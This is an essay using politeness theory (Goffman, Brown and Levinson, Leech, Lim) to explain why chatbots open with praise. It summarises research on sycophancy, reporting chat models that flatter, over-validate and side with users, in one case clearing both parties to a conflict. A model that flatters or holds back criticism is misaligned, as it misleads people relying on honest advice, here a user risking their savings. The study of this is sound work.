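# Why chatbots open with praise: Brown and Levinson's politeness theory and its predictions

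## Opening praise and the idea of face

Opening praise is a positive evaluation of the user, or of the user's question, plan or work, at the start of a reply from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A familiar example is "Great question!" People also open with praise when they talk to each other, and linguists were studying why long before chatbots existed. The best-known account is politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in an essay, *Universals in language usage* (1978), and reissued as a book, *Politeness* (1987). They compared Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and English in Britain and the United States, and found that speakers of these unrelated languages build polite sentences in very similar ways. They explained this through face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Much of what people need to tell each other threatens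 that self-image, and polite wording reduces the threat. On this theory, a compliment before a criticism softens the criticism.

Take an invented case. A user tells a chat model that they are going to put their savings, $60,000, into opening a café. They have found a corner unit near the station, they will do the baking themselves, and they expect the café to cover its costs within four months. The message contains no question. The reply could open in at least three ways:

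- Praise alone: "What a fantastic plan! A corner site near the station is an inspired choice." The rest of the reply repeats the plan as a tidy list and wishes the user luck.
- Praise followed by a criticism: "A corner site near the station is a great choice. But four months is too short to cover your costs, and the plan leaves you nothing in reserve."
- A hedged criticism without praise: "I may be missing something, but four months looks a little short to cover your costs, and the plan doesn't seem to leave much in reserve."

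Both critical replies then advise keeping half of the savings in reserve and not signing the lease yet. They carry nearly the same information and both sound polite, so a polite criticism does not have to begin with praise. The praise-only reply raises the opposite puzzle of why a reply would include praise when it has nothing to soften.

### Praise, agreement and validation

Much of the research on this behaviour uses the term sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with, validation of or praise for the user. A reply can contain any one of these without the others. "Yes, four months should be enough" is agreement, because it accepts the user's claim without commenting on how good the plan is. "It's natural to feel nervous before a step like this" is validation, which accepts the user's feelings or offers comfort without evaluating the user or their work. "This is a really well-thought-out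 plan" is praise, and a reply that opens with it can still go on to reject the four-month estimate.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Sycophantic Praise*. They define praise as a positive evaluative statement about a user's attributes, performances or products, and they treat "I understand why you feel that way" as validation because it evaluates nothing. The distinction is less clear in practice. Their scheme counts "That's correct" as the weakest grade of praise, though most people would call it agreement. When two of the researchers independently sorted 1,909 sentences into three types of praise and a category for no praise, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is reliable enough for counting praise, but many sentences are borderline.

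Not all praise is sycophantic, either. Whether praise is excessive depends on what the user has done and what one would expect of them. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a child who solves 5+5 may earn a compliment, but the same compliment would be absurd for a mathematics professor. If the café plan is good, a reply that opens with "this is a strong plan" is giving an accurate judgement.

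Praise also has different targets. "You're a born entrepreneur" praises the person, "You've clearly put weeks of work into this" praises the effort, and "This is a strong plan" praises the result. Psychologists separate these because they affect people differently. Praise of the person tends to tie self-worth to success, while praise of effort is associated with greater persistence. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise of the result was the most common type in all four models they tested. They looked for praise in every sentence of a reply, so the finding isn't specific to openings, but it suggests that chat models more often compliment the café plan than the person who wrote it.

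Few studies isolate the first sentence of a reply. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) comes closer than most, defining sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user "prior to or around the answer", whether or not the user's claim is correct. But this definition still groups compliments before the answer with those after it. The distinction matters for the café because "Your choice of site is excellent" could soften a criticism if it came first, but would have to repair damage already done if it came last.

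Other studies do not measure praise separately. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called ELEPHANT, which scores replies to requests for personal advice on five behaviours: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect action (suggesting ways of coping when the situation calls for a bigger change) and acceptance of the user's framing. Across eight models, 76% of replies to about 3,000 open-ended questions contained emotional validation, compared with 22% of answers written by people. This measure covers comfort and reassurance anywhere in the reply, so a model could score high on it without ever praising a user's plan.

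Praise appears in the ELEPHANT examples under other headings. One user asks how to become more positive and friendly, and the model's reply begins, "First of all, it's great that you recognize your progress". Another user asks whether they were wrong to leave their rubbish in a park with no bins, and the reply clears them of blame and calls their intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng and colleagues use the first reply to illustrate indirect language and the second to illustrate moral endorsement, so a total for either category would not measure how often praise occurred.

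### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman established face as a concept in the study of conversation with his 1955 essay "On Face-Work", later reprinted as the opening essay of his collection *Interaction Ritual* (1967). Goffman begins with a person's "line", the view of the situation and of themselves that their words and behaviour express. Other people will read a line into what someone does, whether or not that person meant to take one. Face is the positive social value that the person claims through that line. The café user presents themselves as someone with the judgement and energy to run a business, and this face is at stake in the exchange.

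Face in this sense does not sit inside the person. Goffman locates it in the flow of events in an encounter, where it depends on what others say and do, and describes it as "only on loan" from society. If the encounter supports a better image than the person expected, they feel good, and if it falls short they feel hurt. Nor is any of this confined to people in the same room: the essay's first sentence covers "mediated contact" as well as meetings face to face, so the written form of a chat is no obstacle to applying the idea to the user. (Goffman had human participants in mind on both sides, which is a harder matter.)

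People ordinarily protect one another's face as well as their own, and Goffman calls these efforts face-work. Someone about to do something offensive may first explain why the other person should not take it badly, or may adjust a judgement slightly to leave the other's self-respect intact. Opening with praise before criticism looks like face-work of this kind. Goffman also borrows the phrase "to give face" from Chinese usage, for helping another person take a better line than they could otherwise have managed. This does not require an offence, so "An inspired choice" can give the café user face even if the reply contains nothing else.

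Brown and Levinson divided Goffman's concept of face in two. Positive face is the wish to be approved of and to have one's aims thought desirable. The eLanguages page *social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton teaching resource, quotes them describing it as the want "that his wants be desirable to at least some others". Negative face is the wish to act freely and not be imposed on. It is called "negative" because it is a wish for others to refrain from something, not as a criticism. The café user has both wishes. They would like the reader of their message to think that opening a café is a fine thing to do, and they would like to decide for themselves what happens to their money.

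The division changes the concept as well as refining it. Goffman's face emerges from an encounter, and different events could give the same person a different face. In Brown and Levinson's model, as summarised in Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, face consists of two sets of wants that people in every culture have, and speakers reason about how to satisfy them. Watts (2009) argues that this significantly alters Goffman's notion. But it also allows the theory to make predictions, because if the wants are always there, one can ask which of them any sentence runs against.

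A face-threatening act is an utterance, such as a criticism, request or refusal, that goes against someone's positive or negative face. Brown and Levinson sorted common acts by the face they threaten. In eLanguages' list, disagreement, disapproval and criticism threaten the hearer's positive face, while orders, requests, reminders, warnings, suggestions and advice threaten the hearer's negative face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for instance by apologising.

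The critical replies to the café user threaten both positive and negative face. "Four months is too short" contradicts the user, and "the plan leaves you nothing in reserve" finds fault with their work. Both threaten positive face because they imply that something the user wanted others to approve of does not deserve approval. "Keep back half of your savings" and "don't sign the lease yet" threaten negative face because they push the user towards one course of action in a decision that is theirs, even if the advice is excellent and kindly meant. A face-threatening act need not be rude, or even unwelcome on balance. A user may be grateful for the warning about the reserve and still find it unpleasant to hear.

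"A great choice" appeals to the user's positive face, so it softens the criticism more directly than the advice. The hedge "I may be missing something" mainly respects negative face, because it leaves the user room to disagree. Even praise can impose slightly on the user, since a compliment invites a response and may suggest that the speaker wants something.

Some studies of chat models classify correction differently from Brown and Levinson, who held that it chiefly threatens positive face because it tells people they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues treat avoiding correction as a way to protect the user's negative face. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), on romantic relationship advice, uses the same classification, in which too much attention to positive face yields undue praise and too much attention to negative face yields a failure to correct. Praise should often accompany correction if Brown and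 Levinson's classification is right, because praise is a natural remedy for a threat to positive face. There is less reason to expect praise if correction mainly threatens negative face by imposing on the user, since hedging would then be the more obvious remedy.

### How a chat model is made

All of this describes people, who have a face of their own and some idea of what they are about to say. A chat model produces its opening sentence differently. Developers first train a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. That writing includes many polite remarks, such as congratulations to friends with new businesses, teachers' comments that begin with a strength, and reviews that begin with a kind word. A network that predicts such text well can also produce it.

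The model next goes through preference training, which adjusts it towards replies that human raters, or a reward model that imitates them, score higher. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model on those choices and then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher. If raters even slightly prefer replies that begin with praise such as "What a fantastic plan!", this training can make such openings a habit. Finally, the company that runs the service usually adds standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which may call for a warm tone or forbid flattery.

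A model generates its reply from beginning to end, so it writes the compliment before the criticism that the compliment might be there to soften. Many current models first produce working text that the user may never see, and the criticism may already be in it. Others go straight to the reply, so no draft of the criticism exists when the praise appears, although the message about the café may already be enough to make the network's internal calculations favour a criticism later on.

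### Three views of the same sentence

Suppose a reply to the café user begins with "A corner site near the station is a great choice." Brown and Levinson use "redress" for wording that reduces the damage a face-threatening act does, and on the redress account the praise softens a threat that comes later in the reply. On the face-giving account, the praise pleases the user whether or not a threat follows, as in Goffman's "to give face". On the training account, the praise is a habit produced by training and instructions, and it depends little on what follows in this particular reply.

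A sentence of praise does not by itself show why a chatbot produced it. Goffman made a similar point about people: they may save another's face out of affection, from a sense of duty, or to avoid a quarrel, and a description of the practice does not reveal the motive. But the three accounts predict opening praise in different places. If the redress account is right, praise should tend to come before criticisms, refusals and unwelcome advice, and become more common as the threat to face grows, so a user who is about to lose their savings should receive more of it than one who has picked a poor colour for the awning. If the face-giving account is right, praise should be just as likely when the plan is sound and the reply contains no bad news. If the praise is a habit, it should appear in response to messages like those that received praise in training, whatever the rest of the reply says, and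 change when the company retrains the model or rewrites its instructions.

These expectations overlap because raters may have preferred criticism that came with a compliment, in which case preference training would produce the pattern that the redress account predicts. The most informative replies are therefore those for which the accounts make different predictions. They can show whether praise disappears when there is no criticism to soften and grows when there is more.

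## The first view: praise softens a criticism to come

On Brown and Levinson's theory, praise is one of several ways to make a criticism easier to take, and it suits some criticisms better than others. A speaker with something unwelcome to say judges how seriously it threatens the hearer's face, then picks wording that gives enough protection. The theory therefore predicts when praise should appear and when some other wording should replace it. (It assumes a speaker who reasons from goals to the best means of reaching them, and Watts (2003), in *Modelling linguistic politeness (II)*, doubts that politeness reduces to reasoning of that kind.)

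### Five ways to deliver bad news

Brown and Levinson give the speaker five choices, from the most threatening to the least. Dimitrova-Galaczi illustrates them with someone who wants the dishes washed. "Wash the dishes" is bald. "How about washing the dishes for us?" uses positive politeness by appealing to fellowship. "Could you do the dishes?" uses negative politeness by leaving the hearer room to refuse. "I wonder if we have any clean dishes" is a hint. The fifth and safest choice is to say nothing.

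A chatbot has the same choices when it replies to the café user, who expects to cover their costs within four months:

1. Say it baldly: "Four months is too short."
2. Use positive politeness: "The corner site is a great choice, but four months is too short."
3. Use negative politeness: "I may be missing something, but four months looks a little short."
4. Hint: "A lot of cafés find their first winter hard."
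5. Leave the estimate alone.

The hint differs from the three more direct versions because the user could miss it. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a teaching handout, calls an act "on record" when the speaker's intention is clear, and "off record" when the wording is too ambiguous to hold the speaker to one meaning. The remark about winter could be a warning or small talk. A question can work similarly. In *Chinese Politeness*, Chen discusses a recorded conversation in which someone said "selling" cigarettes by mistake. The listener only asked, "From selling cigarettes?", and the speaker changed it to "buying". Chen suggests that people let others correct themselves because this threatens positive face less. Asking "Four months?" would give the café user the same chance to correct themselves.

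Bald wording isn't always rude. People shout "Watch out!" in an emergency, and they tell a stranger "Your headlights are on!" without a compliment first, because the stranger benefits from knowing. Much of a chatbot's criticism also benefits the user. If the café user plans to sign the lease this afternoon, "Don't sign it yet" could be appropriate, even though a lot of money is at stake.

The safest wording has drawbacks, so speakers don't always choose it. A bald remark is quick and clear, and it can earn the speaker credit for frankness, while a hint may be missed. Too much redress can also mislead. If a chatbot apologised for two sentences before correcting "cofee" to "coffee", the user might wonder what else was wrong.

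People may also hint for reasons the theory leaves out. In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, Pinker objects that Brown and Levinson assume people in conversation always cooperate, although a speaker's goals can conflict with a hearer's. A speaker might hint to avoid responsibility for a remark rather than to spare the hearer's feelings.

Withholding a criticism removes its threat to the listener's face, so there is nothing left for praise to soften. The theory can therefore explain why the praise-only reply to the café user leaves out the criticism, but not why it contains praise.

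### Where praise fits

Brown and Levinson list fifteen strategies of positive politeness, and praise belongs mainly to two of them. One is to notice the hearer's interests, wants, needs or possessions, and the other is to exaggerate interest, approval or sympathy. When a chatbot writes "You've found a site that commuters will walk past every morning", it notices something the user has done, and when it writes "an inspired choice", it exaggerates its approval. The theory therefore predicts that some praise will be warmer than the plan deserves.

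Agreement and validation also appear on the list. Speakers can seek agreement, or avoid disagreement through token agreement and white lies. They can also give "gifts", which include sympathy and understanding as well as goods. "It's natural to feel nervous before a step like this, but four months is too short" softens the criticism with validation rather than praise. A study that counted only praise would miss this redress, so if it found little praise before criticisms, that would be weak evidence against the redress account.

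Some wording is harder to classify. Brown and Levinson treat hedging opinions as positive politeness when it avoids disagreement, but they also list hedging as a negative politeness strategy, so "a little short" could be either. Deference can be ambiguous too. A researcher might count "You know this neighbourhood far better than I do" as praise because it is a positive remark about the user, but it can also serve as negative politeness because it shows respect and leaves the decision to the user.

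None of this requires praise to come first. The evidence on order comes from conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk. Chen recounts their finding that people tend to agree or accept promptly and simply, but when they disagree or refuse, they often hesitate and put something pleasant first, such as "I agree, but". In one recording, a person turning down an invitation to coffee began, "Well that's awfully sweet of you". Brown and Levinson explain this difference by arguing that a refusal, unlike an acceptance, threatens the other person's face.

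This pattern supports the redress account of openings in human conversation, since the pleasant words come before the bad news. It is less direct evidence about praise, because appreciating an invitation is closer to thanking someone than to complimenting their plan. The recordings show that people use such openings, but not how often they choose praise over a hedge.

People who criticise themselves get a different response. Chen cites an exchange in which one person says "I'm so dumb" and the other immediately disagrees. Agreeing would be hurtful. A user who writes "this is probably a stupid plan" invites the same kind of contradiction, so a reply that opens with "It's not stupid at all" may be repairing the user's self-inflicted damage to their face rather than preparing them for criticism. A test of the redress account should therefore separate these messages from ones in which the user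 presents the plan confidently.

### The weight of a threat

Brown and Levinson propose that a speaker chooses among the five strategies according to the weight of the threat, which is a simple sum:

weight = distance(S, H) + power(H, S) + imposition

S is the speaker and H is the hearer, here the chatbot and the user. Distance is how socially remote the two are from each other, and it is the same in both directions. Power is how far the hearer can make their own plans and view of themselves prevail over the speaker's. It depends on who is speaking, so an employee criticising a manager faces a more powerful hearer than a manager criticising an employee does. Imposition is how serious the act is in a given culture. For a criticism, this includes how strongly it goes against the hearer's wish for approval.

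Brown and Levinson did not set numerical boundaries between the strategies, so the numbers here are invented to show how the theory works. Suppose each quantity runs from 1 to 5, so the weight runs from 3 to 15. Suppose also that a weight of 3–5 calls for bald wording, 6–8 for praise, 9–11 for hedging, 12–13 for a hint and 14–15 for silence. "Praise" here stands for positive politeness in general, and "hedging" for negative politeness.

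| What the chatbot has to say | Distance | Power | Imposition | Weight | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular user has made a typo | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Bald correction |
| The café plan has one weak assumption | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Praise, then criticism |
| A stranger who owns a restaurant chain has made the same assumption | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | Hedged criticism |
| An eminent stranger's life's work fails | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | Silence |

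The typo needs no softening. The weak assumption in the café plan is more serious, but a compliment on the site softens the criticism enough. For the owner of the restaurant chain, the flaw is no worse, so imposition stays at 3. But distance and power each rise by two points, which moves the reply from praise to hedging. Telling an eminent stranger that their life's work fails gets the highest possible score, and the theory predicts that the speaker would rather not say it.

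Dimitrova-Galaczi explains that positive politeness, such as praise, is riskier than negative politeness, such as hedging, because it assumes some closeness between speaker and hearer. This is why the theory predicts that hedging will replace praise when the threat grows. A friend can say "great choice of site" without presuming anything, but the owner of forty restaurants might wonder why a stranger's approval should matter. A hedge avoids this problem because it doesn't claim any closeness.

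### Praise belongs to the middle of the scale

The theory predicts more redress overall as a criticism becomes more threatening. Praise should become more common at first, then give way to hedging, apology and deference as the threat grows further.

The café user scores 2 for both distance and power. If the only problem is an ugly colour for the awning, imposition is 1 and the weight is 5, so the chatbot can say it directly. An imposition of 2, 3 or 4 brings the weight into the range for praise. If the chatbot has to say that the plan will probably cost the user all their savings, imposition is 5 and the weight is 9, which calls for hedging. On these numbers, the worst news should come with less praise than moderately bad news.

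For a user who scores 1 on both distance and power, praise becomes the predicted choice at an imposition of 4 and remains so at 5, because even the most serious criticism has a weight of only 7. The restaurant owner scores 4 on both, so even the lightest criticism has a weight of 9 and praise is never predicted. Making a criticism more serious could therefore increase praise, reduce it, or leave it unchanged, depending on the user.

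This flexibility makes the theory hard to test with praise alone, because a researcher could make any of these patterns fit by choosing suitable scores afterwards. To test it fairly, researchers need to set the expected scores in advance, use more than two levels of seriousness, and count hedges as well as compliments. If praise declines as criticisms become more serious, the theory passes this demanding test if hedging increases and fails if blunt criticism replaces the praise.

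With the other two quantities held steady, the predictions for opening praise are:

- **Imposition:** Praise should be rare before trivial corrections, more common before moderate criticisms, and less common again before very serious ones, where hedges should replace it.
- **Power:** Users with a little power over the speaker should receive more praise than users with none. Users with a great deal of power should receive more hedging and deference instead.
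- **Distance:** A fairly familiar user should receive praise where a close friend would get a blunt remark and a complete stranger would get a hedge.

These patterns may appear only in part, because the other two quantities can set the scale's starting point too high or too low. Replies that contain no criticism, refusal or unwelcome advice are a simpler case, because the redress account predicts no praise in them.

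Because the formula adds its three scores, it gives the same total of 7 to a trivial correction to a complete stranger with no power (5+1+1) and a devastating criticism of a close friend with no power (1+1+5). It therefore predicts praise in both cases, although positive politeness assumes a closeness that only the friend has. Distance may push speakers towards hedging more strongly than an equal rise in imposition does. An experiment could test this by comparing replies with the same total weight but different scores for distance.

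The wording of a reply doesn't reveal whether the speaker was responding to distance, power or imposition. In *Derivative hypotheses*, a chapter of the 1987 book, Brown and Levinson explain that the three combine into a single estimate of risk, and that speakers can exploit the ambiguity. Their example is "Hey, Harry, how about lending me your new car!" The speaker uses a breezy tone to suggest that borrowing a new car is a small favour, and hopes Harry will accept this. Harry may instead think the speaker is claiming too much friendship or authority, and take offence.

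Opening praise can work in the same way. A chatbot that says "Love this plan!" to a first-time user could be treating the user as a friend in the hope of becoming one, or making the coming criticism seem smaller than it is. Friendly wording may be an attempt to reduce the weight of a threat, so it doesn't prove that the weight was low to begin with. Real conversations can show that praise and criticism occur together, but researchers need to vary one quantity at a time to find out which quantity matters.

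### How to score a chatbot and its user

Power is the hardest quantity to score, because two reasonable readings of the user's position lead to different predictions about the same reply. A user can give a reply a low rating, order the chatbot to rewrite it, or close the window, like a demanding customer. But the chatbot may know far more about small-business finances, and a user who relies on its judgement is more like a patient consulting a doctor. If the user is like a customer, power might score 4, which brings the total weight to 9 when added to the café plan's distance of 2 and imposition of 3, and calls for hedging. If the user is like a patient, power might score 1, for a total of 6, which calls for praise.

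Brown and Levinson treat all three quantities as dependent on context, which helps a little, because a user may have more power while giving instructions and less while asking whether the figures add up. Researchers can also avoid deciding who has more power overall by keeping the plan the same, changing only what the user says about their own position, and seeing whether the replies contain more redress as the user's apparent power grows.

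Distance is also a problem, because the formula gives both sides the same score. Someone might use a chatbot every day for a year and feel that they know it well, while the chatbot keeps no record of their earlier conversations and has nothing to distinguish them from a stranger. Human relationships can be lopsided too, but rarely to this extent.

Imposition depends on what the user wants from the reply. A user who writes "Find every hole in this plan" is asking for criticism, so pointing out the four-month estimate threatens them less than it would if they had only shared exciting news. *What's in an FTA* (FTA stands for face-threatening act) goes much further, arguing that no act is threatening in itself and that the weight formula does not work. It argues instead that the seriousness of a threat depends on how much a person's face changes and how much face matters at that moment. The participants'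 reactions ultimately determine both.

The argument rests largely on a close study of one moment in one encounter, which can show that a general formula sometimes fails but not how often. The objection still matters for chatbots, because it means that a researcher can't identify threats just by listing criticisms and refusals. The same sentence about the four-month estimate could hurt one user and relieve another. Asking people how unwelcome a reply would be measures imposition better than counting the negative remarks in it.

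### Compliments can also threaten face

Brown and Levinson list compliments, along with expressions of envy and admiration, among the acts that can threaten the hearer's negative face. If a guest keeps praising a vase, the host may feel some pressure to offer it or put it away.

This doesn't carry over well to a chatbot, because a chatbot won't take the corner unit near the station. But compliments create other kinds of pressure. People may play a compliment down so as not to seem conceited, and praise for a plan can make the plan harder to give up. A user having second thoughts about the lease may feel a little less free to abandon the plan after reading "What a fantastic plan!"

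Some people also hear a compliment as a sign that criticism is coming. If a chatbot praised users only before criticizing them, regular users could learn to treat the praise as a warning, and it would do very little to soften the criticism. Praise softens criticism best when the hearer can take it at face value, which is easier if compliments sometimes come without criticism.

A compliment supports the hearer's positive face but also threatens their negative face. Between friends that threat is small. A powerful stranger, however, may resent the suggestion that they need encouragement, and then the compliment adds to the threat of the criticism it was meant to soften. This may help to explain why speakers switch from praise to hedging.

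### What Brown and Levinson conceded in 1987

The prediction that praise belongs in the middle depends on the order of the five strategies, and Brown and Levinson became less certain of that order. Chen notes that the 1987 version of the theory is essentially the 1978 version with a 54-page introduction reviewing the research published in between. In that introduction, Brown and Levinson acknowledged that they might have been wrong to rank positive politeness, negative politeness and hints on a single scale, as if using one excluded the others.

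Hints caused part of the difficulty. The linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka had found that speakers of Hebrew and English judged indirect requests such as "Could you do the dishes?" more polite than hints, although the theory ranks hints higher. The hearer has to work out what a hint means, and that effort can itself be an imposition. The café user may be more irritated by the hint "A lot of cafés find their first winter hard" than by a carefully hedged warning.

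Mixed strategies are a bigger problem for the prediction about praise. Brown and Levinson gave them their own section in the book, and a reply can easily combine them: "The corner site is a great choice. I may be missing something, but four months looks a little short." This reply contains both praise and a hedge, so it doesn't belong to either band alone. If speakers routinely combine the two, praise need not disappear when a criticism becomes very serious. It could stay at the same level while the hedging increases.

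The weaker prediction is that hedging grows faster than praise as the weight of the threat rises. This is more realistic but harder to disprove, since it allows a serious criticism to begin with a compliment. The prediction for replies without a threat does not depend on the order of the strategies.

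## The second view: praise pleases the user and needs no criticism to soften

Unlike the redress account, the face-giving account can explain why the praise-only reply to the café user contains praise, because people enjoy approval whether or not bad news follows. Linguists have argued for similar views of human politeness since the 1980s. One of the main tests of chat models is based on the idea that models protect the user's face too much.

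### Politeness without a threat

The linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed in *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983) that polite speakers follow six maxims: tact, generosity, approbation, modesty, agreement and sympathy. Under the maxim of approbation, a speaker criticises the other person as little as possible and praises them as much as possible. A speaker who cannot praise honestly can avoid the subject, use a euphemism or say nothing. For example, after a friend sings badly at karaoke, a speaker might say that the friend seemed to be having fun.

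A chatbot that followed this maxim would leave out the four-month problem and compliment the site, as the praise-only reply does. Leech's list also separates behaviours that researchers often group as sycophancy. Praise falls under approbation, accepting a user's claim falls under agreement, and comforting or congratulating the user falls under sympathy. But "as much as possible" is too vague to determine how much praise an ordinary café plan should get, or why one user would get more than another.

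Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that Brown and Levinson's 1987 book is a theory of how people soften face-threatening acts, not a theory of politeness. They see this softening as only part of the work that people put into their relationships. They class behaviour as impolite, merely appropriate, polite or over-polite. Appropriate behaviour goes unnoticed because everyone expects it, while polite behaviour goes noticeably beyond what the occasion requires. Locher and Watts suspect that people dislike over-polite behaviour about as much as rudeness.

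Their examples include two sets of compliments from a dinner party in Philadelphia, neither of which was followed by criticism. At the end of the meal, the guests told the cook that her dinner was "fantastic" and "delightful". Locher and Watts consider these compliments merely appropriate rather than polite, because guests could hardly leave them out. Earlier, one guest had told the hosts' teenage daughter that she grew more beautiful every time they met, and had repeated it with some enthusiasm. Nobody expected that compliment, so the family could well have heard it as polite.

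Opening praise from a chatbot could be of either kind. If users come to expect "Great question!", it becomes like complimenting the cook, in that they barely notice it but may find a reply without it curt. "An inspired choice" is more like the compliment to the daughter, and it could please the café user or seem excessive.

A defender of Brown and Levinson could reply that silence after dinner would have hurt the cook, so the compliments did prevent a threat. That is probably true, but if a lack of praise counts as a threat, every reply without praise contains one, and the redress account no longer predicts where praise will be absent. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers have to count only threats in the reply itself, such as criticisms and refusals.

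Locher and Watts show that people praise each other when there is nothing to soften, but not how often. They analysed five extracts from conversations they had taken part in, and relied on their own reading of what the other speakers felt. They also doubt that an analyst can predict what people will find polite.

### An experiment with small talk

Lim (1988) had earlier measured this kind of politeness in an experiment for a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *A New Model of Politeness in Discourse*. Lim objected that Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a tool for delivering unwelcome messages. Suppose you help someone and they leave with only "see you later". They haven't criticised you or asked you for anything, but you may still feel slighted because you expected thanks. Lim drew on Goffman's idea that people enter an encounter expecting a certain level of support for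 their face. Simply having a relationship with someone therefore creates an obligation to give them face, and a threatening act increases that obligation.

For positive face, Lim's formula is:

obligation = a × power − b × distance + c + threat

Power and distance mean the same as in Brown and Levinson's formula, and a, b and c are positive constants. The constant c is the obligation between equals who are extremely close. If the speaker does nothing threatening, the last term is zero but the rest of the obligation remains, so this formula predicts approval even in harmless small talk.

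The formula differs from Brown and Levinson's in two other ways. It subtracts distance, so people owe more approval to friends than to strangers. Negative face has a separate formula, which adds distance, so a speaker can owe a hearer both approval and restraint. In Lim's model, a greater threat to positive face always calls for more approval or a softer way of disapproving, so praise need not give way to hedging as a criticism becomes more serious.

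Lim's first experiment tested the prediction about small talk. A hundred students imagined meeting a man called Mike Miller in a hallway, ten minutes before a class, and wrote out what the two of them would say in greeting and parting. Miller was a classmate for half the students and a professor for the other half. Within each half, some students imagined knowing him very well and others hardly at all. Three judges then rated how much approval each script expressed, how confident and exaggerated it was, and how much deference it showed, for example through respectful forms of address.

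Both kinds of politeness appeared. The average score was 9.24 for approval and 1.03 for deference, and both were reliably above zero. The judges found no softened disapproval or softened imposition in any script, which fits Lim's assumption that greetings and partings threaten nobody. The approval scores varied with the relationship:

| | Miller is a classmate | Miller is a professor |
|---|---|---|
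| Student knows him well | 8.28 | 14.64 |
| Student hardly knows him | 5.76 | 8.28 |

Students expressed more approval to a professor than to a classmate, and more to someone they knew well. Each effect was small, explaining about 5% of the variation in approval scores, whereas the listener's power explained 68% of the variation in deference. The students' empathy and verbal aggressiveness had no detectable effect on approval or deference, though Lim had expected them to.

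The experiment supports the face-giving account, but the instructions made compliments likely. They mentioned that Miller had had his hair cut, was wearing a nice spring coat and looked refreshed, which gave the students something to admire. The test against zero is also easy to pass, since the average rises above zero as soon as some scripts contain approval. The result shows that people will give approval when there is an opening for it and no bad news to soften, but not that nearly everyone paid a compliment, because individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

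### How much chat models protect face

The main application of this idea to chat models is the ELEPHANT benchmark. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. A model can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge to them, and no criticism has to appear in the reply. The latest version has four measures:

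- **Validation:** the reply comforts the user or accepts their feelings and perspective.
- **Indirectness:** the reply hedges or makes vague suggestions when it could give clear guidance.
- **Framing:** the reply accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them.
- **Moral sycophancy:** the model takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side the user is on.

For the first three, another model, GPT-4o, reads each reply and marks the behaviour as present or absent. Cheng and colleagues then subtract the rate in human answers to the same messages from the tested model's rate. A score of zero means that the two rates are equal, and a score of 0.50 means that the model shows the behaviour 50 percentage points more often than people do. Three human annotators checked 150 examples for each measure, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time.

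The human answers used for comparison come from two collections. One contains 3,027 requests for advice on matters such as relationships and loneliness. The other contains 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the poster in every case, and the top-voted comment on each post serves as the human answer.

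Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their results on the advice questions barely differ from those of the early version, from 2025:

| Share of replies with the behaviour | Early version: models | Early version: people | Latest version: models | Latest version: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 76% | 22% | 72% | 22% |
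| Indirect language | 87% | 20% | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% | 88% | 60% |

The paper's measures changed more than its numbers between versions. The early version scored indirect action, which Cheng and colleagues found in 53% of model replies and 17% of human ones, but the latest version drops this measure. The early version also counted how often a model cleared a user whom the Reddit forum had blamed, which happened in 42% of cases. A model could do that without flattery if its moral standards differed from the forum's.

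The latest version addresses this problem by presenting both sides of a conflict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the point of view of the person who was at fault. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for the smallest Llama model.

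On the posts where the forum had blamed the user, the models validated the user 50 percentage points more often than the top-voted comments did. Gemini was an exception and validated users about as often as the human commenters. These commenters were judging strangers in public, on a forum that exists to assign blame, and a friend or counsellor might have offered more comfort. The gap therefore shows that models are warmer than Reddit commenters, but not that they are warmer than everyone a user might ask.

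Newer models still score highly. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the tests on the blamed posts and the two-sided conflicts with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model in its consumer app and through its developer interface. Averaged across the four measures, ChatGPT showed face-saving behaviour in 82% of cases in the app and 64% through the developer interface. Claude and Gemini also scored higher in their apps, while DeepSeek scored lower. A model's score can therefore depend on how people reach it. This matters for the face-giving account because the user's face is the same in both places.

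### Face-saving is not the same as praise

Neither the early nor the latest version of the ELEPHANT benchmark measures praise separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well the early version's measures identify replies that human annotators thought praised too much. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored 0.76, while a method the team designed for praise scored 0.92. High face-saving scores are therefore fairly weak evidence that a model overpraises.

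ELEPHANT's validation score mostly measures warmth. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) showed this in *FIGS* with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair began with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one then reached a justified conclusion while the other just endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's scorer found validation in all of the justified replies and 96% of the endorsements. Among correct replies in a second test, it found validation in 94% of the warm ones but only 8% of the cold ones.

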